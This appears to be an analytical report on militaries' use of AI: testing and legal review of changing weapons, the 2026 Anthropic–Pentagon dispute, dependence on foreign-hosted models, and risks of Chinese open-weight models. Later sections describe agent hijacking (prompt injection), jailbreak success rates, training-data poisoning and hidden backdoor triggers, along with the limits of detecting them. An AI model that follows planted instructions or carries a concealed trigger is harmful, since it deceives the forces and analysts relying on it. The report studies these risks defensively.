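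The White House memorandum that ordered the update to the directive also asked for standard methods of testing and verifying AI for national security. The methods were due on 3 October 2026, for review before any publication, and no public version appears to exist. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision of the directive and asked how the department would limit the risks if the new text "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". His concern is reasonable, because a revision could keep every sentence about human judgment and still weaken the testing that this judgment depends on.

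### Does retesting every change prevent learning?

Critics of the directive argue that retesting every change makes it impossible to use systems that learn in the field. The arithmetic partly supports them. If 100 drones each fly three times a day and adjust their parameters after every flight, they produce 300 new versions a day. At 16 hours of testing per version, the brigade would need 4,800 hours of testing a day, and each drone would have replaced its version before that version passed.

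But the directive requires "appropriate" testing, not a full programme after each adjustment, and the brigade doesn't have to let each drone learn on its own. It can collect the data from all 300 flights, train one new version a week, test it once and install it on every drone. The drones learn more slowly, but each benefits from the others' data. The brigade also knows which version made a given mistake.

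Some onboard adjustments are safe enough without new tests if testers have already covered the whole range. For example, a drone might adapt its camera's exposure to the light within tested limits. A learned controller may have more freedom if a simple backup can always take over. Neither arrangement suits a classifier that identifies targets, because if it keeps learning over the battlefield, the enemy can mislead it with planted examples that no labeller checks. A sensible commander would therefore refuse to let a weapon keep learning this way, even though critics ask for it.

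### When a change needs a new legal review

A legal review determines whether it would be lawful to use a weapon that behaves as testing shows. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to review new weapons and methods of warfare, but it doesn't specify when a modified weapon counts as new. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its own directive requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

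Taken literally, that could require a review for every new set of parameters, which would either stop retraining or turn the reviews into a formality. A workable approach is for the lawyers to record the facts their first opinion depends on: the types of target, the places and times of use, the role of the operator, and the highest acceptable rate of particular mistakes. A change then needs only a note with the test results, unless it exceeds any of these limits, in which case the lawyers review it before anyone uses it.

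| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on striped trucks, with the same targets and area | Usually not | The weapon does the same job, if tests show no increase in dangerous mistakes |
| Add pickup trucks to a list of tanks and launchers | Yes | Many civilians drive pickups |
| Move from open sea to a busy harbour | Yes | Far more civilians are within reach |
| Extend the search from 10 minutes to an hour | Yes | More can change after the commander last checked the area |
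| Adopt a version that marks buses as launchers more often | Yes, if the rate exceeds the recorded limit | The earlier opinion relied on fewer mistakes |
| Correct the colour of a map symbol | No, unless it could mislead the operator | The weapon's behaviour is the same |

Retraining the model on striped trucks is the case most likely to go wrong, because it looks routine. If the new version recognises more trucks but also mistakes buses for launchers, the change becomes a legal matter rather than a technical one. Only the test results show this, so the lawyers need the error rates for each type of object as well as an overall score.

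The legal review is separate from the senior officials' approval that some autonomous weapons need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior approval but not the legal review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior approval when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules or the armed services' general duty to have modifications reviewed, so under the 2023 text, urgency alone does not justify fielding an untested weapon.

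### New models within 30 days

By contrast, a strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 requires the latest frontier models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) instead says that suppliers must be able to deploy their latest models in that time, and quotes the memo as making this a "primary procurement criterion". On that reading, a supplier has to be ready within 30 days, but a unit could take longer to adopt the model.

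The order is reasonable because companies have often reported waiting many months for a security approval, sometimes more than a year. If a supplier releases a new model every three months and each approval takes nine months, the force is always three versions behind the model available to the public, which an enemy could already be using.

GovCIO Media reports that the memo's remedy includes rapid reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's authority to operate instead of repeating the review. That makes sense for security, since the same software on a similar network has much the same flaws. Reciprocity could save months of paperwork, but it doesn't work for performance, which still has to be tested for each new use. A language model that summarises supply reports well at one headquarters may confuse place names in another theatre, and an image model tested over desert may fail over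 snow.

Thirty days is enough for the four-day procedure but not for the six-week one, unless the supplier gives testers the model before its release. The order also applies to the kind of model that the department's main test manual leaves out. Holland & Knight notes that the memo calls for measures of how fast the leading projects deploy AI, with monthly reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. A manager who has to report delays every month, but not errors, will be tempted to shorten the tests. Each monthly report could also include how many hard cases the new version failed and how often a unit had to roll it back.

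A force can meet the 30-day deadline by introducing a new model for some tasks before others. It could offer the model to staff who draft and summarise documents, and keep the old version for targeting until the longer tests are complete. This requires the supplier to keep the old version available and not to replace it without notice. The White House memorandum supports such a condition by directing agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that the government knows of and approves any material change a company makes to an AI system the forces depend on.

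## Depending on a model that a foreign supplier hosts

A foreign-hosted model runs on computers controlled by a supplier under another state's jurisdiction. The user sends requests over a network and gets answers, but never holds the model's parameters. A contract can require the supplier to keep an old version available, but only the supplier can do so.

Suppose a headquarters in a medium-sized European state uses a language model, hosted by an American company, to summarise 1,200 intelligence reports a day. Eight analysts check the summaries at four minutes each, which takes each analyst ten hours a day. Summarising a report by hand takes 20 minutes. If the model suddenly becomes unavailable, the same eight analysts can summarise 240 reports in the same hours, leaving 960 unread.

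### What a host can do to its user

The host can withdraw the service within seconds by closing the account. The service can also go down without the host choosing to withdraw it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts that during the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served customers from many countries. Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate military targets, so a force that rents a model may depend on a data centre that another country's enemy wants to destroy.

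The host can change the model version, and the headquarters may notice only that the summaries read differently. The host can also make the model refuse requests. In 2025, a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A disease agency can usually wait for such a fix, but an intelligence staff on the first day of a war may not have time.

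The headquarters can detect some of these changes by running its set of 200 typical requests every night. If a new version refuses 2% of all requests, there is a 98% chance that it will refuse at least one of the 200. But refusals tend to cluster by subject. If the new version refuses only reports on nerve agents and none of the 200 requests mentions them, the test will miss the change.

Gupta worries about a "soft kill switch", in which a host quietly slows the service or makes the model less accurate at its government's request. She gives the example of a 200-millisecond delay in targeting but cites no case in which a host did this. That delay hardly matters to people reviewing targets, even at 72 seconds each. It could matter to software that steers a vehicle, but such software should not depend on a distant server. A small loss of accuracy is more worrying because staff could easily mistake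 it for drift.

The host can usually see the data too, because encryption protects a request on its way but the host's computers normally have to decrypt it before they can answer. Even without the reports themselves, a list of requests could reveal that the headquarters has become interested in a particular bridge.

Finally, the host has to obey its own government. Under the American CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel American companies to produce data they store anywhere in the world, so using a data centre in Europe does not prevent US access. China's National Intelligence Law similarly requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the security services.

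### Wei and Shu on "decision sovereignty"

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state can keep a person in charge of every decision and still lose control, because the supplier determines which options that person sees. They use "decision sovereignty" for a state's authority over six elements of a decision that AI supports:

| Element | What the state controls | Example at the headquarters |
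|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A summary may justify a second look at a site, but not a strike |
| Routing | Which model or person gets each task | Reports on nerve agents go to a second model |
| Version | Replacement, rollback, version pinning and the timing of upgrades | Nobody upgrades in the middle of an operation |
| Constraint | Refusals, limits on use and when to involve a senior officer | The headquarters decides which requests are off limits |
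| Audit | Logs and the origin of information | An officer can look up which version wrote a summary |
| Action | Final approval | A commander signs, above all where people could die |

Wei and Shu also describe five ways in which a supplier, even one without bad intentions, can gain influence without holding any command. It can build its own restrictions into the model or the terms of service, and it can change the model's version. It can threaten to withdraw the model or raise its price, which affects negotiations even if it never does so. It can withhold the reasons for the model's behaviour, so that officers can't reconstruct why a request failed. Finally, staff gradually adapt to what the model does well, until the supplier's rules seem like the natural way to work.

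Their remedy is to treat every model as a replaceable part. State-owned software would sit between the staff and the models. It would choose a model for each task, apply the state's rules, keep the logs and hold back any action until an authorised person approves it. To check whether a force has achieved this, they ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

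Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental. They built no system for the paper and timed no change of supplier, and other researchers can't test the internal methods of their design because they keep those as trade secrets. The list is still a useful checklist for a contract. Its weakest assumption is probably that one model can easily replace another. Software can convert two models' answers into the same format, but the models will still make different mistakes, so analysts who have learned where one goes wrong have to start again with the next. The five pathways describe ordinary commercial behaviour, but a foreign customer also has to plan for orders from the supplier's government.

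### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

The 2026 dispute tested a military's dependence on a supplier in its own country. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms, which Anthropic did not control. According to the district court, once a model was running there, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, or see the department's requests. Anthropic's limits on use existed only in the contract.

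In the autumn of 2025, the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The department's main objection was that military decisions belong to the government and its officers, and that no vendor should be able to veto lawful ones. An official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that the two categories had wide grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Under Secretary Emil Michael said he doubted that the software would keep working, because Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and parameters and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He also said that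 at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. Thayer (2026), writing from outside government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

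Anthropic's main reason was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company said it based its proposals on knowing how its models fail and did not mean to second-guess operations. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and told the department it did not object to the use its executive had asked about. It pointed out that it had no technical means of stopping a deployed model, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

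On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, though those that depended on them had six months to do so, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

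The first rulings already pointed in opposite directions. A judge in San Francisco sided with Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The main rulings followed in August and September:

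| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | A law about adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems | A broader law of 2018 about manipulation by "any person" |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |
| On control of the model | Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department is running it | Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version |
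| On motive | The government unlawfully punished the company for its public views | The department acted because the company refused an essential contract term |

The two findings about control are compatible. A deployed model stays the same, but the department would eventually need a new version to keep up with changes in the world, and Anthropic would have shaped that version's behaviour. The appeals court wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The district court noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss hidden changes.

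The appeals court majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that motives are irrelevant under the 2018 law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in an operation. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception but not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing and being designated a threat.

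On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. No decision appears to have been made public by early December. For now, of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 law stands.

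### How long the replacement took

The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which put the deadline in early September. The Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven by 20 March (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But the wider military kept using Claude in the Iran campaign while it waited for a replacement, according to Washington Post sources cited by McNamee. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean summary (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The removal therefore took about seven months, a month longer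 than planned.

Replacing a model is slow, Scientific American explains, because engineers have to remove each integration separately and the new model must pass security reviews before it goes onto a classified system. Operators also spend months learning each model's characteristic failures.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men have an interest in a smooth transition, and neither gave measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to tools missing from those systems, not to the new models.

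Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. By May it had agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so the seven are not interchangeable. The wider choice still protects the Pentagon, but it protects a foreign force less because all seven answer to the same government.

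### What a foreign customer could have done

A foreign defence ministry in the Pentagon's position would have had few ways to pressure Anthropic. It could not have invoked the Defense Production Act or stopped American agencies from buying Claude. If its contract was worth 0.1% of the supplier's revenue, threatening to leave would have changed little. It could still have refused the terms and moved to another supplier, if it had time.

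The ministry would be in a worse position if Washington ordered a supplier to cut it off. Gupta writes that Anthropic had a US court and an injunction, whereas a foreign military client "has none of that". This is slightly overstated, because a contract can provide for arbitration and foreign customers can sometimes sue in American courts. But a court that would not suspend a designation for an American company during a war is unlikely to order continued service to a foreign army. Even if the ministry won damages two years later, it would have gone without the model when it needed reports summarised.

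European law offers little help either. Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely. That leaves diplomacy, which depends on relations that may already be bad if the service has stopped. The buyer therefore has to do almost everything useful before a dispute, while the supplier still wants the contract.

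### When other services stopped

Customers have had varying amounts of warning before suppliers withdrew related services. In August 2025 the Guardian and Israeli partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. By then the unit had reportedly moved the data out and planned to use Amazon's cloud. The unit had seven weeks between the report and the shutdown, and a large competitor was available.

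Ukraine had much less warning in March 2025, when the United States paused intelligence sharing to pressure Kyiv over peace talks. The satellite company Maxar also suspended Ukraine's access to imagery it supplied through an American government programme. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, but no European state could match the American satellites and warning systems. Sharing resumed after about a week, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire.

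F-35 fighters need mission data files, which help their sensors identify radars and other threats. American teams produce or help to produce these files for most allied users, and Britain and Australia prepare theirs in a shared laboratory at an American air base in Florida. Without new files the jet would still fly, but it would get worse at recognising threats as the enemy changed its radars. The Pentagon's 2025 denial that the aircraft had a "kill switch" doesn't address this gradual loss.

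| Case | What stopped | How fast | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Some Microsoft storage and AI services | Seven weeks after the first report | Reportedly another American cloud |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | American intelligence and some satellite images | Within days | European intelligence, in part |
| F-35 users | No known stoppage of mission data | Protection would fade over weeks or months | Very little, for most users |
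| Ukrainian sea drones, 2022 | Starlink coverage near Crimea, which its owner had decided not to activate | During the attack | Nothing, and the boats washed ashore |
| Planet Labs' customers, 2026 | Images of Iran and the surrounding war zone, at the White House's request | No end date, with exceptions case by case | Images from other companies, where available |

Gupta describes the last two cases. The five cases show that a private owner, a newspaper investigation or an allied government can cause a withdrawal, so a promise from the supplier alone covers only part of the risk. The customers who coped best already had an alternative. The F-35 is the hardest case because its mission data are so specific to the aircraft that no competitor sells a substitute.

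### Safeguards and what they leave exposed

How long a force goes without a model depends on two numbers:

gap = time to replace the model − notice

If the headquarters took as long as the Pentagon to replace a model, about 210 days, 30 days' notice would leave it without a replacement for 180 days. If it had already tested and approved a second model, switching might take three days, and 30 days' notice would be ample. A force therefore gains more from replacing a model faster than from negotiating longer notice, though it needs some of both.

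Version pinning is the easiest term to get. The supplier keeps the model at a fixed version until the user decides to change it. Users miss improvements in the meantime and often pay more, since the supplier has to keep the old version running. The headquarters never holds the hosted model's file, so it can't check the fingerprint and has to rely on the supplier's word and the nightly 200 requests.

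A notice period gives the force time to act before the supplier changes or withdraws a model. Gupta proposes contracts that forbid suppliers from withdrawing during an active conflict and require them to disclose material changes in a model's accuracy or abilities. Suppliers will charge for such promises, and a government order will usually override them. The contract should at least require the supplier to report such an order immediately, where the law allows it.

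With a local copy, the parameters sit on the state's own computers. The Pentagon had something close to this with Claude Gov, which is why the district court could find that Anthropic was unable to switch it off. The work at the headquarters would not need a large data centre. At 1,200 reports a day, one arrives every 72 seconds, so a server that takes 30 seconds to summarise each report would be busy for ten hours a day. Engineers and security would cost more than the hardware, and the state would also have to persuade a company to hand over its most valuable asset. If the copy needed a licence key that the supplier renewed every month, the supplier could still disable it. The copy also becomes dated, and running it locally does not remove any hidden behaviour it may contain.

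A second supplier protects well against ordinary failures. If each service is unavailable 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year, and the failures are unrelated, both are down together for less than an hour a year. But an order from Washington could stop two American services at once, so the second should come from a different jurisdiction or run locally. The force has to test both models after every change and let analysts use both regularly, or the analysts won't know the second model's faults when they need it.

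State-owned logs and approval steps come closest to what Wei and Shu propose. Software on the headquarters' own network records every request, answer and version, and an officer must approve each answer before anyone acts on it. The force pays to build and maintain this software, and each approval takes time. The logs let the force prove that a model changed and give a new supplier real examples to test against, just as the force's own sensor recordings do for image recognition. They can't show why the model refused a request or keep the service running.

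The last safeguard is a fallback that people have practised. The headquarters could switch the model off for one day a month. One analyst would spend 30 seconds on each of the 1,200 reports, ten hours in all, to pick out the urgent ones. The other seven would then summarise 210 by hand. That is 30 fewer than if all eight started at the top of the pile, but they would be the urgent ones. The other 990 would be late, which does some harm even in peacetime, but a commander who never accepts those delays won't know whether the fallback works.

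| Safeguard | Main cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Fees and missed improvements | Withdrawal, and changes the user can't see |
| Notice period | A higher price | Government orders and sudden failures |
| Local copy | Computers, engineers and a willing supplier | Ageing, and faults already in the model |
| Second supplier | Twice the testing and training | One government's order to both |
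| Own logs and approval steps | Software and time | Loss of the service itself |
| Tested fallback | Delayed work on practice days | Most of the volume |

A small force that has the resources for only two of these measures should probably choose the logs and the fallback, because neither needs the supplier's consent. Pinning and notice are worth asking for in any contract, but they depend on the supplier, whose behaviour they are meant to restrain.

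### National models or managed dependence

The case for a national model is that the state decides when to change it, which requests it refuses and who sees the data, and no foreign company can cut it off. Among European states, France has gone furthest toward a national model. It set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and bought a classified supercomputer, and in January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral to run models on French infrastructure. But HPE, one of the two companies chosen to build the supercomputer, is American.

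Gupta considers most national projects an illusion for this reason. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, but its national model runs on Nvidia chips. India has deployed more than 38,000 AI processors, all of them foreign, and 90% of its AI computing runs on American servers. She argues that a state can know exactly what its own model produces without knowing whether its next shipment of chips will arrive.

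A foreign-hosted model and a national model on foreign chips both depend on foreign suppliers, but a host can cut off its model immediately, whereas chips in a national data centre keep working for years after their maker stops deliveries. That gives the state time to buy elsewhere, negotiate or make do with old equipment. A national model on foreign chips is therefore much safer in a sudden crisis, although it may fall behind in a long crisis.

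Those who prefer managed dependence on allies reply that the best models come from a few companies in the United States and China. These two countries have 90% of the world's computing power, according to one estimate that Gupta quotes. A middle power that insists on its own model may give its analysts a worse tool every day to guard against something that may never happen. Britain has mostly accepted this reasoning. In September 2025 its defence ministry gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract to supply a cloud isolated from the public internet, and announced a partnership with Palantir. NATO has bought Palantir's version of Maven. Shared suppliers make it easier to exchange data with American forces, though Wei and Shu argue that allies could use different models as long as their rules for logs, limits and approvals are compatible.

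The headquarters can roughly compare the hosted model with a national one. If the hosted model makes a serious mistake in 4% of summaries and the national one in 8%, the national model makes 48 more serious mistakes a day, or 17,520 a year. If the supplier withdraws the hosted model, 960 reports go unread each day. Assuming an unread report does as much harm as a wrong summary, the national model is better only when the headquarters expects to lose the hosted one for more than 18 days a year. But withdrawals are most likely in a crisis, when reports matter most. If each report matters ten times as much in a crisis, the threshold falls to less than two days a year.

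The headquarters could also combine the two approaches by using the hosted model on ordinary days and keeping the national one tested and ready. If the supplier withdrew its model, the headquarters would then have 96 wrong summaries a day instead of 960 unread reports. The main costs of the second model would be computers and testing. This arrangement works for summaries because people check them and most can wait a few minutes. Software that guides a weapon or defends a network within seconds should run on the state's own computers from the start, since there would be no time to switch.

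Buying from another middle power still leaves the buyer dependent on a foreign supplier. France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment of the Rafale fighters it sold to India, so India needs French authorisation to make substantial changes, including adding its own weapons. A European state that switched its headquarters from an American model host to a French one would have a supplier whose interests were closer to its own, but it would still need the same clauses, logs and fallback.

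## Running a model that was trained abroad

Suppose the headquarters that summarises 1,200 reports a day gives up its American host and downloads an open-weight model from China. Its engineers run the model on a server disconnected from the internet, so nobody abroad can withdraw it, change its version or read the reports. But the engineers don't know what text the model was trained on, and its maker has already shaped which questions it refuses and how it describes disputed events. The downloaded model would also contain any hidden behaviour that someone planted during training.

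Many states face this choice because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. A month later Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat it in a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for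 open-weight models from most of 2025. A state can run a Western open-weight model instead, but it will usually be weaker.

### What the American evaluations measured

| Model | Evaluation | Design | Ability compared with US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, against four US models | The best US model led on almost every benchmark |
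| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Cyber, software, science and maths, plus political questions in four languages | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on long cyber and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, plus hijacking and misuse tests | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
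| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Writing exploits, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the US leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2 |

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, much as a receiving state would. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary said the DeepSeek results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has also published results that favour foreign models, which weakens any suspicion of bias against them. For example, it found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

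### Four risks

The most ordinary risk is that the model works less well in the user's language, on its terrain or with its equipment. A Chinese model isn't necessarily bad at other languages. On a multilingual knowledge test, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.2%, against 87.7% for GPT-5 and 77.7% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. But an average can hide one weak language. If the model makes serious mistakes in 4% of the headquarters' 700 English reports and 10% of its 500 local-language ones, the overall rate is 6.5%, but 50 of the 78 reports with serious mistakes are in the local language. CAISI's published tests don't cover terrain or military equipment, so a force has to test the model on those itself.

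Political slant is the second risk. CAISI put politically sensitive questions to Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. On an earlier set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI looked only for Chinese party narratives, so these scores don't measure whether American models have a slant of their own. Slant could matter a good deal in a summary of Chinese-language sources on Taiwan, though it hardly matters in a report on fuel deliveries. Omissions are a particular concern because an analyst can't spot them without reading the original.

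The third risk is weak resistance to manipulation. One form is agent hijacking, also called prompt injection. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow planted instructions. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Another form is jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hijacking is the greater danger to the headquarters, because an enemy could plant instructions in papers it expects the staff to capture.

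GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, using four malicious tasks and three ways of delivering them, and none worked. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Part of the gap may come from outer filters, which were switched on for the American models and which GLM-5.2 lacked. A force could add its own filters. Vulnerability to hijacking varies from model to model, so a result for one Chinese model is poor evidence about another.

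The fourth risk is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a certain word, subject or situation. CAISI has not reported backdoors in any of these models, but its published tests weren't designed to detect them. The maker could plant a backdoor by choice or under orders from its government. An outsider could also plant one by corrupting text that the maker later collects from the web.

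Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much corrupted text it takes to poison a model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of corrupted documents needed stayed nearly constant, even though the largest model was trained on 43 times as much text as the smallest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 250 documents were enough, that 100 generally were not, and that the 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

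The experiment undermines the idea that a few bad pages have no effect in a huge training set. But these models are small by current standards, and the planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leave launchers out of its summaries.

### What a receiving state can check

The engineers should first check that they have the file the maker published by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one on the maker's page. They should also choose a file format that stores only numbers, because some older formats can run a program when someone opens the file. They can repeat a few of the maker's published test scores, as CAISI did, to catch a damaged or badly configured copy. These steps detect tampering on the way from the maker to the headquarters. A matching fingerprint does not show what the maker put in the model,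 and the fingerprints will still match if an intruder changed both the file and the fingerprint on the page.

Next, staff test the model on the headquarters' own reports, because a developer's published scores can overstate how well a model performs. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models two months older, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to one that was eight months older. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public set of maths problems but lost by 44% to 60% on a software test that CAISI keeps private. The headquarters could use 600 old reports, half of them in the local language, with summaries that analysts have already checked. The test would reveal ordinary weaknesses and, if some reports cover disputed subjects, some of the model's slant.

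A clean test result is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Even if the trigger were just three words in a row, a vocabulary of 50,000 words would allow 125 trillion combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 requests a second would take about 4,000 years. The 3 ÷ *n* rule for clean trials doesn't help either, because whoever chose the trigger will have picked something that ordinary requests don't contain.

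*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six open-weight models with planted behaviours. Repeating the same request exposed a backdoor in only one of 120 combinations of model and request. Feeding each answer back in as the next request flagged five of the six models but caught only 19% of cases.

The headquarters can also compare the model with one that somebody else trained. If both summarise all 1,200 reports and differ on something important in 5% of them, an analyst can settle the 60 disagreements in four hours. Unlike testing beforehand, this comparison continues during operations, so it could catch a backdoor on the day the trigger appears. It works only if the two models don't share the same fault, and their independence is hard to establish. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that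 researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, agreement between GLM-5.2 and an American model is weaker evidence that their summaries are correct.

Holding the parameters lets the engineers examine the model's internal workings, which the user of a hosted model normally can't do. Several recent methods look promising:

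| Study | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases without running the model | Two very small models, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) | Distinguished all eight models with backdoors from harmless ones | The test material has to come close to the trigger's subject |
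| *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) | Near-perfect detection of a complex trigger | Two more common methods did little better than chance on it |

The second method doesn't need the exact trigger. In one case the trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter, and the method raised the alarm for Harry Potter in general and for obsession with other fictional worlds, which could give an analyst a lead to follow. However, the researchers in these studies knew that their models contained a backdoor, and most of the models were far smaller than GLM-5.2. *BackFlush* (2026) adds that most detection methods assume a narrow, explicit trigger and miss planted misinformation or behaviour that depends on meaning. An alarm is a good reason to reject a model, but a model that raises no alarm may still contain a backdoor that these methods can't detect.

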